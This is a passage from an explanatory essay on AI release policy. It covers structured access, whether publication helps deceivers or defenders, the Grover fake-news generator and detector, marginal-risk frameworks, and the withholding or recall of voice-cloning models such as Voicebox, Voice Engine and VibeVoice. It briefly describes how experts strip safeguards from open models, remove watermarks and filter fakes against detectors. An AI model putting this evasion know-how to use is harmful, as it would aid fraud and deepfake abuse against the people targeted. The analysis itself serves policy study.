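Shevlane's idea of structured access starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. A developer who shares the file can't take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on. The developer can instead keep the file and let people use the tool.

Controlled release requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. The developer can build them into the software, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, or into procedures, such as checking customers before giving them an account. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around those rules by altering the model or building a similar one. Keeping the weights private prevents much of this. A customer could still collect the model's outputs and train an imitation on them, so the developer may also cap the number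 of requests.

OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3 as generally safe, such as picking out keywords in a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones like social media posts case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could watch what customers did and block those who broke them. Shevlane doesn't count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI had no control over how people used or altered the versions it had published.

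Critics object that structured access leaves a few companies to decide who may use important technology. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that free downloads don't distribute power in the way people suppose, because someone who downloads a model can use it but has no say over how anyone else does. That is a good point about deceptive media, since a woman gains nothing from being able to download an image generator that other people use on her photographs. But having outsiders set the rules resolves the critics' objection only where such outsiders exist and have real authority. Otherwise the company decides alone, often with a commercial interest in the decision.

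Hosting also costs money that many university laboratories don't have. Shevlane suggests a shared service that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide who could use them.

### Why a released model may still be out of reach

Releasing a model makes it available, but people may still be unable to use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that access also depends on resources, technical usability and usefulness for a given purpose.

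The hardware an open-weight model needs can keep most people from using it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B would take at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 excluding servers. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. However, people can rent such machines by the hour, and much smaller models run on a personal computer.

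Usability can matter more than whether the weights are public. Ovadya and Whittlestone observed that researchers had been able to generate fairly realistic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it instantly, without technical knowledge. Solaiman and colleagues describe apps with a simple interface to an image model, which people have used to make non-consensual intimate imagery, including by and against minors. A hosted model with a convenient website may therefore be more accessible than downloadable weights for someone who can't program.

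A model's usefulness depends partly on language. A voice model that speaks only English is of little use to a fraudster who telephones people in Thailand. Adding Thai would help both Thai speakers and fraudsters, and there may be fewer people there to monitor abuse.

Developers sometimes rely on technical difficulty to limit who can use what they release. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention researchers who published code but deliberately made it hard for non-experts to use. But only one expert has to overcome the difficulty. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove an open model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. Access can therefore keep growing after a release even if the original developer does nothing more.

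### Four difficulties in drawing a line

All these options assume that a developer can recognise which work needs caution. Ovadya and Whittlestone identify four reasons why this is hard.

In the composition problem, separate pieces of harmless research become dangerous together. For example, one team might publish a program that reduces the sound of a person's voice to a list of numbers, so that transcription software can tell speakers apart. Another might publish a speech synthesiser that takes such lists as input. Neither team would have built a voice cloner, but anyone could connect the two programs to make one. To foresee this, a reviewer would have to know what everyone else had already published and guess what they would publish next.

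In the slow drip problem, research advances in such small steps that no single step looks dangerous. A voice-cloning model might need two hours of a person's speech, then twenty minutes, then thirty seconds. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one, and Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the accumulated change. It would also help to compare each new model with what the public could do on a fixed past date, not only with the previous release.

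The conflation problem, that speech researchers and impostors both want a convincing human voice, is less hopeless than it sounds, because a synthesiser can be perfectly natural without copying any particular person. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest limiting an image system to certain faces, and a developer could likewise restrict a speech model to the voices of actors who have agreed. (Once people have the weights, they may be able to remove the limit.)

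The defector problem arises when some groups hold back and others publish anyway, perhaps gaining a competitive advantage. By early 2026, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That August, GLM-5.3 scored about as high as leading closed models such as Claude Fable 5 on a combined index of abilities. These are mostly language models, and the gap may differ for voice or video. Still, a developer who withholds a model usually delays the risk by only months.

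### Five plans for one voice model

Suppose a university laboratory builds a model that can say any typed sentence in a person's voice, given thirty seconds of their speech. It runs on a good home computer. People who are losing their speech to illness could use it to keep their own voice, and criminals could use it to impersonate a relative on the telephone. The laboratory considers five plans.

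| Release plan | Who can use the model | Who can study it | What the laboratory can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and sample recordings only | The laboratory, and later any team that manages to rebuild the model | Readers can examine the method but can't test the model | It can change or delete the model, but can't take back the method |
| Weights for approved researchers | Approved groups, and anyone they pass a copy to | Approved groups, in depth | It can stop approving people, but must trust those with copies to delete them |
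| Hosted service with accounts | Account holders, for requests the laboratory accepts | Account holders can test the output but can't inspect the weights | It can correct the model, close accounts or end the service, but can't recall recordings |
| Hosted service, then open weights after six months | Account holders at first, then anyone | Account holders can test the output at first, then anyone can examine the weights | It has the powers of a host until publication and almost none afterwards |
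| Open weights and code at once | Anyone with a suitable computer, or with access to a website that runs the model | Anyone with the skill | It can ask websites to remove the files, but can't reach downloaded copies |

Three weeks after a laboratory releases a model, a criminal uses it to imitate a man's daughter and persuades him to send money. If the laboratory runs the model as a hosted service and keeps records, it may find the request, close the account and give the police whatever it knows about the customer. It can also start requiring proof that the person being imitated has agreed, but none of these steps gets the money back. If the criminal used a copy from an approved researcher, the laboratory must first find out who leaked it, and by then the copy may have spread. If the weights are public, the laboratory may never learn that its model was involved.

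Publishing only a paper would probably have prevented this call, unless another group had already released something similar. But it would have left the patients without their voices and kept anyone outside the laboratory from testing the model. The hosted service is better for the patients if they have a reliable connection and don't mind sending recordings of themselves to a stranger's server.

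The plan with a six-month trial may be a sensible compromise for honest users, but it is less useful as a test of what criminals will do. A careful fraudster has little reason to use a service that keeps records when the same model will soon be free to download, so a lack of misuse during the trial is weak evidence about what will happen after release. The laboratory would learn more by fine-tuning the model for misuse before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to treat worst-case tests of this kind as a necessary step before any open-weight release of a leading model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developers had reported doing them.

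## Does publication help deceivers more than defenders?

A laboratory that publishes a voice cloner gives it to criminals, but also to the banks, telephone companies and researchers who want to stop them. People who favour openness often argue that the defenders gain more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out the conditions under which this is true. They took the idea of an offence-defence balance from international relations, where scholars use it to compare how easy attack and defence are with a technology such as the machine gun. They applied it to knowledge by asking whether sharing a result helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent the misuse.

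They choose to consider only intentional misuse and to set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and better science. A paper could therefore make fraud somewhat worse and still be worth publishing.

### Who gains from a release

Publication makes no difference to a criminal who would have had the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this factor "counterfactual possession". Attackers may discover a method independently or learn it from one another, so one capable criminal can supply many others who could not have found it themselves.

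During the debate over text generators, it was unclear whether governments that spread disinformation already employed people who could build such models. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some might, but they object to judging the risk by the most capable attackers, because many others have little expertise or computing power. Even a team that can rebuild a model from a published paper might never have thought of the idea behind it.

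Publication helps attackers only if they read the research and can use it. Some pay no attention to it, and others lack the money or skill to apply it. Attackers can sometimes use defensive research too. For example, a forger can learn what to fix from a precise account of how a detector recognises cloned speech.

The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use its findings but not skilled enough to have discovered them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

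Different parts of a release help different people. A new scientific idea matters most to strong researchers who had nearly found it themselves, while code, weights and finished tools extend the benefit to people with less and less skill or money.

### Why people are harder to patch than software

Defenders may also already know what a publication would teach them. A company like Facebook employs many AI researchers, so it may well discover a new kind of attack before criminals do and learn little from a published warning. Warnings are most useful when a danger is hidden, as with the many undiscovered flaws in computer programs, but a voice cloner has an obvious criminal use.

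Defenders who do learn something new still need people to work on a remedy, a remedy that works, and an affordable way to spread it. Defenders of software usually have all three. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers are also quite likely to find a software flaw without help, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think it reasonable to publish software flaws once the manufacturer has had time to prepare a repair.

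Publishing a flaw in locks helps defenders less, because the flaw is slow to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, with a system that had no master key. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear weapons.

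Shevlane and Dafoe compare many misuses of AI to flaws in locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. In a 2019 case they discuss, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise one another by voice. This ability is useful, and nobody would want to give it up. Telling the public to distrust familiar voices would make every honest call harder, and people who become suspicious of fakes may also stop believing things that are true.

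A company can take the cheaper step of requiring its accountants to call back on a known number before they send money. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that defenders will find some technical, institutional or behavioural answer to many misuses. But these defences are a reason to publish a model only if they depend on its publication, and a company can adopt a call-back rule without seeing the voice cloner's weights.

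Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will aid misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned about the factors involved but did not measure how much fraud any publication had caused or prevented.

### An example with 1,000 fraudsters

Suppose 1,000 people want to commit telephone fraud with a cloned voice. Fifty of them could build the tool unaided. If a laboratory published a paper, 100 could do it. With published weights 400 could, and with a free website 900 could. Assume also that everyone who has the tool makes one attempt, that each success does the same damage, and that there is no defence without publication.

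If the laboratory publishes nothing, 50 frauds succeed. If it publishes the weights, there are 400 attempts. Publication then reduces fraud only if it leads to defences that stop more than 350 of them, or 87.5%. In general, if A people could attack without publication and B could with it, the defences must stop more than a fraction 1 − A/B of the attempts.

| What the laboratory publishes | People who can attempt the fraud | Share of attempts that defences must stop | Share they must stop if half of all attempts would fail even without publication |
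|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 100 | Over 50% | Over 75% |
| Weights | 400 | Over 87.5% | Over 93.75% |
| Free website | 900 | Over 94.4% | Over 97.2% |

The last column differs only in assuming that banks already stop half of all attempts, so only 25 frauds succeed if the laboratory publishes nothing. This lower starting point makes it harder for publication to reduce fraud. Good existing defences limit the damage a release can do, but they also leave less fraud for new defences to prevent.

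The difference between publishing weights and publishing a website may not last. If one of the 400 people who can run the weights sets up a free website, 900 people will have the tool and the laboratory will need the defences in the bottom row.

However, counting the criminals who could use a voice cloner may exaggerate the harm of a wide release. The 50 who could build one on their own are probably more competent than the rest, and each of them may steal much more.

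### From a capability to a habit

The example also assumes that everyone who can use the tool will use it. Many people won't, and Ovadya and Whittlestone describe three stages between a new capability and lasting harm.

Criminals first have to notice the capability and believe it would help them, which is more likely if they already use something similar, such as edited recordings. A scammer who works for somebody else may also have to persuade a superior that voice cloning is worth the expense.

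To deploy the technology, criminals need people who can operate it and enough published material to reproduce it. If a product has safeguards, such as a check that the speaker has consented, they also need a way around them. A new tool is more useful to them if it fits a routine they already have. For example, people who create fake social media accounts used to copy photographs of real people, which investigators could trace with an image search. They can now use a generated face instead, which has no original to find. Conditions outside the technology matter too. In 2019, callers in the United States could easily make a call appear to come from a relative's number, which made a cloned voice more useful.

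The last stage is sustained use. Criminals will give up on a tool that brings in too little money or gets them caught. If they can't tell how well a tool is performing, they may also abandon an effective one or keep using an ineffective one.

Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" because this process is hard to reverse. Once a tool is easy to use and criminals know it is profitable, they are much harder to stop than they would have been earlier. A lack of misuse so far is therefore poor evidence that a capability is safe, because the capability may still be at an early stage. By 2019, Face2Face, a program that changes a person's expressions in a video as it plays, had existed for three years. Its developers had kept the code private, and no one had turned it into an easy-to-use product. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought the lack of a product made harmful use vastly less likely,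 but one convenient app could have changed that.

They also describe a "disinformation ratchet", in which people use false media to win political power and then use that power to weaken whoever might expose them. This is more speculative than telephone fraud, but if it happened, defences that arrived late might never take effect.

### Grover, a generator published to catch its own output

A team at the University of Washington tried to help defenders by building and sharing the kind of model they would have to defend against. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes this model, Grover, which writes fake news articles and can also learn to detect them.

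Grover had the same architecture as GPT-2 and came in three sizes similar to GPT-2's, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. The team trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. GPT-2 was hard to steer because it only continued a piece of text. Grover treated an article's website, date, authors, headline and body as separate parts and could write any of them from the others. Someone could supply a headline claiming that vaccines cause autism and the name of a respected newspaper, and Grover would write the article in that newspaper's style. It could then invent an author and improve the headline.

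The team paid people to rate 100 articles of each kind. Human-written propaganda scored 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's versions of it scored 2.42. The raters were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the scores mainly reflect style and don't show that anyone believed the claims.

The team trained Grover further on 5,000 generated articles and 5,000 real ones to make a detector. In a test with equal numbers of each, where guessing would score 50%, the detector scored 92%. The best detector based on another model scored 73%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover was the best defence against its own output, and that keeping such generators private would leave people with little protection.

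The detector worked because generated text contains traces of how a program chose the words. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. If the program picks freely from the whole list, it occasionally picks something odd, and the text drifts further and further from human writing. Programmers often prevent this by discarding the least likely words, for example by keeping only the most likely ones that together make up 96% of the probability. But people use unlikely words. If human writing followed the model's probabilities, the chance of 100 words in a row coming from that top 96% would be 0.96 to the 100th power, or less than 2%. A long passage with no unlikely words is therefore suspicious. Another copy of Grover can detect this easily because it ranks words in almost the same way as the copy that wrote the passage.

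The gap between 92% and 73% overstates the advantage of having the generator itself. The winning detector had 1.5 billion parameters, while the rival detectors had at most 355 million. A Grover detector with 355 million parameters scored 79.5% against the largest generator, so size accounted for much of the advantage. The team had also started training the winning detector from a slightly earlier copy of the generator. Defenders can count on having such a copy only when the forger uses a model that they can also get.

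### Generators the detector had not seen

Grover recognised articles by an unfamiliar generator, the full-size GPT-2, with 96% accuracy after training only on real news and its own articles. But GPT-2 was no larger than Grover and worked in much the same way.

Larger generators were harder to detect. Zellers and colleagues wrote that Grover remained an effective detector even when the generator was much larger, but in their tests its accuracy fell below 81% whenever the generator was larger than the detector. The smallest detector scored only 71.3% against the largest generator. This is a problem for the team's case for release, because Rowan Zellers expected serious propagandists to train larger models of their own.

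In another experiment, the team gave a detector at most a few hundred articles from the largest Grover model. This limit is realistic because a website may have seen few examples from a new source of propaganda. The detector did no better than guessing. When the team added thousands of articles from the second-largest Grover model, accuracy rose to about 78%.

This is good evidence that access to generators helps defenders, but it also suggests that they can get some of the benefit without access to the strongest generator. A developer could publish a smaller model, or only a large collection of its output, as OpenAI did with its samples from GPT-2. This would keep the best generator from propagandists, though defenders would have a weaker detector.

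The team released Grover more cautiously than its argument for openness suggested. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers wrote that the team had published the code and the smaller models, but shared the largest model only with research teams that applied, more than 30 of them by then. Zellers gave three reasons for sharing: Grover wasn't good enough to do much damage, since a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to direct it; a serious adversary could afford the roughly $35,000 it cost to build; and researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build detectors.

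These reasons partly conflict. If propagandists would rather train something larger, a detector for Grover protects people only if it also detects the larger model's text, and the tests suggest it would do so less well. Sharing with approved researchers also met much of the need Zellers described. Zellers disliked the arrangement because checking applicants took time and the team had set the rules alone, but it let defenders start work before everyone had the weights. In September 2019 the team dropped the application form and published the largest model, reasoning that other large language models were already out and adding Grover would do little harm.

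### From an accurate detector to a useful one

Like OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, Grover's detector will flag mostly human-written articles when generated ones are rare. Zellers and colleagues accepted that people would have to check its results.

Forgers can also test their fakes against a detector. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the Grover team discarded the generated articles that its detector recognised and found that the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Grover's detector and generator were also hard to separate, and the project page, *Grover* (2019), acknowledged that strong detectors of this kind would also be strong generators.

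Even an excellent detector may be impractical. To catch cloned voices on the telephone, a company might have to monitor private calls, pay for a lot of computing and interrupt some genuine conversations. If a detector caught 92% of cloned voices but covered only half of all calls, it would stop 46% of the frauds. In the example with 1,000 fraudsters, that would not justify publishing even the paper.

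Grover's results come from news articles written by 2019 models, so they don't show how well detectors handle the voices and videos of 2026. Careful viewing by people is becoming a less reliable substitute for detectors. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that a small fraction of the sexual deepfake videos they had seen online looked indistinguishable from real footage. This was their impression and not a controlled test, but they study such videos and presumably know what to look for.

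Developers can make generated media easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can find. Publishing a model's weights weakens this defence. A company that hosts a model can mark everything it produces, but as Tse and colleagues point out, someone who runs downloaded weights can leave the watermark out. If the developer has built the mark into the weights, fine-tuning or editing them can remove it. Watermarks aren't dependable on hosted models either, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people can often remove or alter them.

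### If someone else will publish anyway

Suppose the laboratory with the voice cloner knows that a rival will publish something similar next month. It might decide that withholding the cloner would lose it credit and protect nobody. The Brown students who copied GPT-2 reasoned along these lines, and so did the Grover team when it released its largest model.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the argument that someone else will publish anyway, along with the related claim that a paper adds only a little to what others have published. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten laboratories can build a voice cloner, each can point to the other nine as a reason to publish, and the prediction that someone will publish comes true because they all believed it.

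Advising researchers to withhold a model can't guarantee that criminals won't get it, because one laboratory may publish even if nine others follow the advice. The advice makes most sense while only a few groups can build the model and have some reason to trust one another. It is harder to accept when equally good weights are already online, because a laboratory that withholds its model gives up the benefits of publishing and may prevent very little.

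Kamachee and colleagues disagree even about that case. They answer what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument with research on digital piracy. People can always find pirated films with enough effort, but one study found that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, apparently because many casual users didn't bother to look further. Kamachee and colleagues expect something similar with sexual deepfakes, because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

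The comparison supports making harmful tools harder to find, which a model host can do. It gives less support for withholding one more model when people can easily find several equally convenient ones. It also applies better to a teenager acting on impulse than to a gang that spends months on a fraud and can easily spend an afternoon looking for software.

Kamachee and colleagues add that early releases shape what comes later. Their example is LAION, a collection of images and captions released in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its maintainers released a corrected version in August 2024. By then, developers had used the original to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, and people still use some of these generators. This is a strong argument for care with the first release of a new kind, but a weaker one for later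 precautions, because the corrected collection did not change models that developers had already trained.

### Extra harm compared with what?

The claim that someone else has already published is really a claim about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could do before. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step way to assess it for open-weight models:

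1. Name the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and the resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people. Abusers had long made such images with Photoshop and later with face-swapping programs, but open models let people fine-tune a model on a particular person and then pass it to others with no skill. The models ran on ordinary laptops and even phones, so stopping their spread was unrealistic. The researchers thought it more feasible to act against versions made specially for abuse and against the websites that distributed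 the images.

They reached the opposite conclusion about software that searches for security flaws. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this, and both attackers and defenders already had other automated tools. Such a judgement can quickly go out of date, as Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 showed in 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, including Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper, which they used as their study of voice-cloning scams. Six of the seven didn't fully cover all the steps. This doesn't make those studies wrong, but they couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the harm or that they were harmless.

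Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps don't settle whether to publish. The steps don't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and they can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also conflict with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice, because comparing a release with existing technology counts other people's earlier publications in a developer's favor. The two approaches suit different decisions. Marginal risk is the better estimate of one release's effect, but it has a serious weakness as a rule for a whole field.

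If ten laboratories publish voice cloners one after another, each a little easier to use than the last, each might bring in 85 more of the 1,000 fraudsters from the earlier example. Every laboratory could truthfully say that it added only 85, but together they would have raised the number from 50 to 900. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly coming to the boil. It recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, and only then consider what each release adds.

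The result depends on the starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a comparison with a world without modern AI from a comparison with the most dangerous models already available. The tenth laboratory's cloner accounts for part of an increase of 850 fraudsters under the first comparison, and for 85 fraudsters under the second. The study found that major developers did not consistently say which comparison they were using. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can hide a rise in the total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is strictest about open weights. It says that approving each open release by comparing it with the previous one is bad policy, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the total risk turns out to be too high.

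GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, which means the least careful competitor can lower the standard for everyone else.

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues recommended the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter testing for models well below them. That may be sensible for dangers that only the most capable models create, but it suits deceptive media less well, because a voice cloner doesn't have to match the best closed model to fool a worried parent on a bad telephone line.

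## Why have companies withheld voice-cloning models?

Between 2023 and 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft presented models that could copy a stranger's voice from a short recording. They withheld three of them because they were worried about misuse. Microsoft published a fourth, VibeVoice, but announced eleven days later that it was withdrawing the model.

| Model | Voice sample needed | What the company published | Stated reason for caution | What happened next |
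|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | 2 seconds | Paper and audio samples | Risk of misuse | Outsiders wrote their own version of the code within days |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, previewed March 2024) | 15 seconds | A description, plus preset voices in OpenAI's products | Impersonation, especially in an election year | OpenAI now offers voice cloning to selected customers |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, 2024) | 3 seconds, with better results from 10 | Paper and audio samples | Impersonation and fooling voice-identification systems | In December 2025 Microsoft still had no plans to release it |
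| VibeVoice (Microsoft, August 2025) | A short recording, with no stated minimum | Technical report, code and weights | After release, uses that Microsoft had not intended | Microsoft removed the code, but copies still circulate |

### Copying a voice without training

None of these models needs training on the person it imitates. Meta trained Voicebox on more than 50,000 hours of audiobooks in six languages, according to its *Introducing Voicebox* (2023). The company hid part of each recording, and the model learned to predict the missing sound from the transcript and the surrounding speech. To clone a voice, a user supplies two seconds of someone talking and the words that should come next. Voicebox treats those words as a missing part of the recording and generates them in the same voice.

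*VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method closer to the one behind text generators. A program compresses each second of sound from 24,000 measurements into 7.5 small packets of numbers. A language model reads the packets from the voice sample, then a script with each line's speaker labeled. Another component uses the language model's output to produce new packets, which the program turns back into sound. Ninety minutes of speech takes only 40,500 packets, so VibeVoice can generate a whole podcast with up to four speakers in one pass.

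A voice-cloning model takes a voice sample as an input, along with the text, so a company that hosts the model can inspect each sample and ask whose voice it is. If the company publishes the weights, people can supply samples on their own computers, and the company never receives them.

### Three models that stayed private

Meta cited "potential risks of misuse" as its reason for withholding Voicebox, but did not say which misuse it feared or what would have to change before it released the model. OpenAI, by contrast, had listed the dangers it saw in GPT-2. The Stack pointed out that Meta had released its LLaMA language models that February under a licence for non-commercial research, so Meta apparently thought a convincing voice was riskier than convincing text.

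Meta's paper also described a program that could tell Voicebox's speech from real recordings. The program would have been of little immediate use to a bank, because criminals couldn't get Voicebox and a detector built for one generator may be much less accurate on speech from another.

Outsiders soon started to rebuild the model. *Voicebox*, an entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of public software, lists an unofficial version of the code last updated on 19 June 2023, three days after Meta's announcement. Anyone who wanted to clone a voice with the code alone would still have had to train the model.

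OpenAI's case is different because the public was already using Voice Engine when the company announced that it was withholding the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company built the model in late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023. In November it added a developer service with six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording by a professional actor. OpenAI withheld the ability to supply a new voice.

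On 29 March, OpenAI revealed in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that it had a model that could clone a voice from a short sample. A small group of partners had been testing it since late 2023. They had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let their own users create voices. In one trial, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using only the audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Because the model needs so little audio, it would also make it easy to clone the voice of someone who has posted a single video online.

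OpenAI could not keep voice cloning from the public by withholding its own model. Fortune (2024) reported that several startups were already selling the technology.

Microsoft's researchers said that VALL-E 2 had reached "human parity". According to Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, this means that on two standard collections of recordings, the model's speech scored better than real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. A clone can score higher for similarity because people sound slightly different each time they speak, and the clone may match the sample more closely than another real recording of the same person does. The scores don't measure how often the model would fool a speaker's relatives on the telephone.

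The *VALL-E 2* paper warned that people could use Microsoft's model to impersonate a particular speaker or deceive systems that identify callers by voice. It said a version for real-world use should include a way to check that the speaker approves and a program to detect the synthetic speech. The Decoder reported that Microsoft withheld the model because of these risks. Microsoft also called the model "purely a research project", so it may have had no plans for a product.

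### VibeVoice's eleven days

About a year later, on 25 August 2025, another group of Microsoft researchers released VibeVoice, a voice cloner that anyone could download. It came in two sizes, built on language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues warned that people could use it for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, but their report describes no check that a speaker had agreed to have their voice cloned. They said the model was for research and development only and asked people to use it responsibly. This was only a request, because Microsoft's MIT licence lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the software, including commercially.

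VibeVoice may not have made voice cloning much more dangerous. Peng and colleagues measured how closely each model's speech resembled the voice sample, using a program that turned both recordings into lists of numbers and compared them. The larger VibeVoice model scored 0.692, while an open model from the startup Sesame scored 0.685 and a commercial model from the synthetic-speech company ElevenLabs scored 0.623. The smaller VibeVoice model scored only 0.548. The test used just eight scripts, so small differences in score mean little.

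VibeVoice's main advance was in long conversations, where 24 listeners rated the larger model above competing models for realism. That would help someone fabricate an hour-long interview, but a scam call saying "I've had an accident, please send money" doesn't require long audio.

By 4 September, Microsoft had taken down the code and models, and users had made a backup. The next day Microsoft posted a notice, which is still on its *VibeVoice* project page, saying that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not say what these people had done, how many there were or how it had found out, so other developers couldn't learn much from the episode about which safeguards might have helped.

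In its original notice, preserved in a user's copy of the *VibeVoice* page, Microsoft said the project would stay disabled until it was confident that unintended use "is no longer possible". Microsoft could not have met this condition while other people had the model. In the current notice, Microsoft says only that it has removed the speech-generation code.

Microsoft's withdrawal was also incomplete. In August 2026 the smaller model's files were still on Hugging Face, on Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page. The larger model was available there too, repackaged by someone else as *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*. This copy runs with Hugging Face's own widely used software, so people don't need the code that Microsoft deleted. Another copy, AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, includes the deleted code, restored from a version that users had saved. The MIT licence allows people to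 copy, modify and share the models and code in these ways.

### What a recall can do

Withdrawing a model still makes it somewhat harder to get. Microsoft disabled its online demonstration of VibeVoice, which would have stopped people who wanted to clone a voice but didn't know how to install the model. It also stopped offering the larger model under its own name, so a newcomer has to decide whether to trust a stranger's copy. These obstacles mainly deter casual users, and Microsoft can't retrieve copies already downloaded.

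The recall also hurt researchers who had used VibeVoice as Microsoft intended. They lost access to the official code and had to use unofficial versions if they wanted to continue.

A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than a published one. Six Colors' *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (2026) reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI told customers it would shut off three older text-to-speech models on 6 January 2027. OpenAI was replacing old products, not responding to misuse, but it could shut off a dangerous model in the same way. Withdrawing a model also affects honest users. The app Listen Later reads saved articles aloud with one of the voices being shut off, and many of its customers are visually impaired people who have listened to that voice for years.

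Microsoft took a different precaution with its next open speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, which it released on 3 December 2025 and which starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. The original VibeVoice could turn any recording into the numbers that define a voice. For the new model, Microsoft instead supplied those numbers for a set of voices it had chosen, and told anyone who wanted a different voice to contact the team. Microsoft said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the model respond faster.

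This removes the feature an impostor needs and keeps most of the benefits for someone who wants a program that reads aloud. The patient who wants her own voice back has to ask Microsoft. Because the weights are public, a skilled person may find a way to add new voices, but would have little reason to while the original VibeVoice is still available. The precaution would have protected people better if Microsoft had taken it in August.

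### Did the delays buy time?

The companies delayed access to their models for very different lengths of time. OpenAI's Voice Engine was still in a limited preview in March 2025, according to Best of AI's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025). That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a service called Custom Voices, but only for customers OpenAI considered eligible. By September 2026, OpenAI was offering custom voices with a new conversational model, GPT-Live-1. The company hasn't made clear whether any of these custom voices still run on Voice Engine. About three years passed between OpenAI's first working voice cloner and broader access to Custom Voices.

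The public waited much less time for voice cloning itself. Startups were selling it by March 2024, and free models followed. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) assumed that anyone's voice could be copied from a few seconds of speech. Its example sentences name Chatterbox, a free cloning model, and one reader replied with a version that used another, XTTS v2. In September 2026, Google added cloning from a 30-second sample to its Gemini speech service, according to Constantin's *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (2026).

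Researchers still improved on the withheld models, since the companies kept publishing their methods and scores. Meta reported that speech-recognition software got 1.9% of Voicebox's words wrong, compared with 5.9% for Microsoft's first VALL-E. Microsoft then improved VALL-E. Peng and colleagues and *CuteTTS* (2026), a later paper on speech synthesis, both cite the Voicebox paper. Publishing the research was good for science, but it also meant that a company could help others build a rival model even while keeping its own weights private.

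Among the companies that withheld voice-cloning models, OpenAI made the best case that it had used the delay well. It began showing the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, months before it told the public. When it announced Voice Engine, it urged banks to stop using a customer's voice as proof of identity. It also called for public education about deepfakes, better ways to trace where a recording came from, and laws to protect people's voices.

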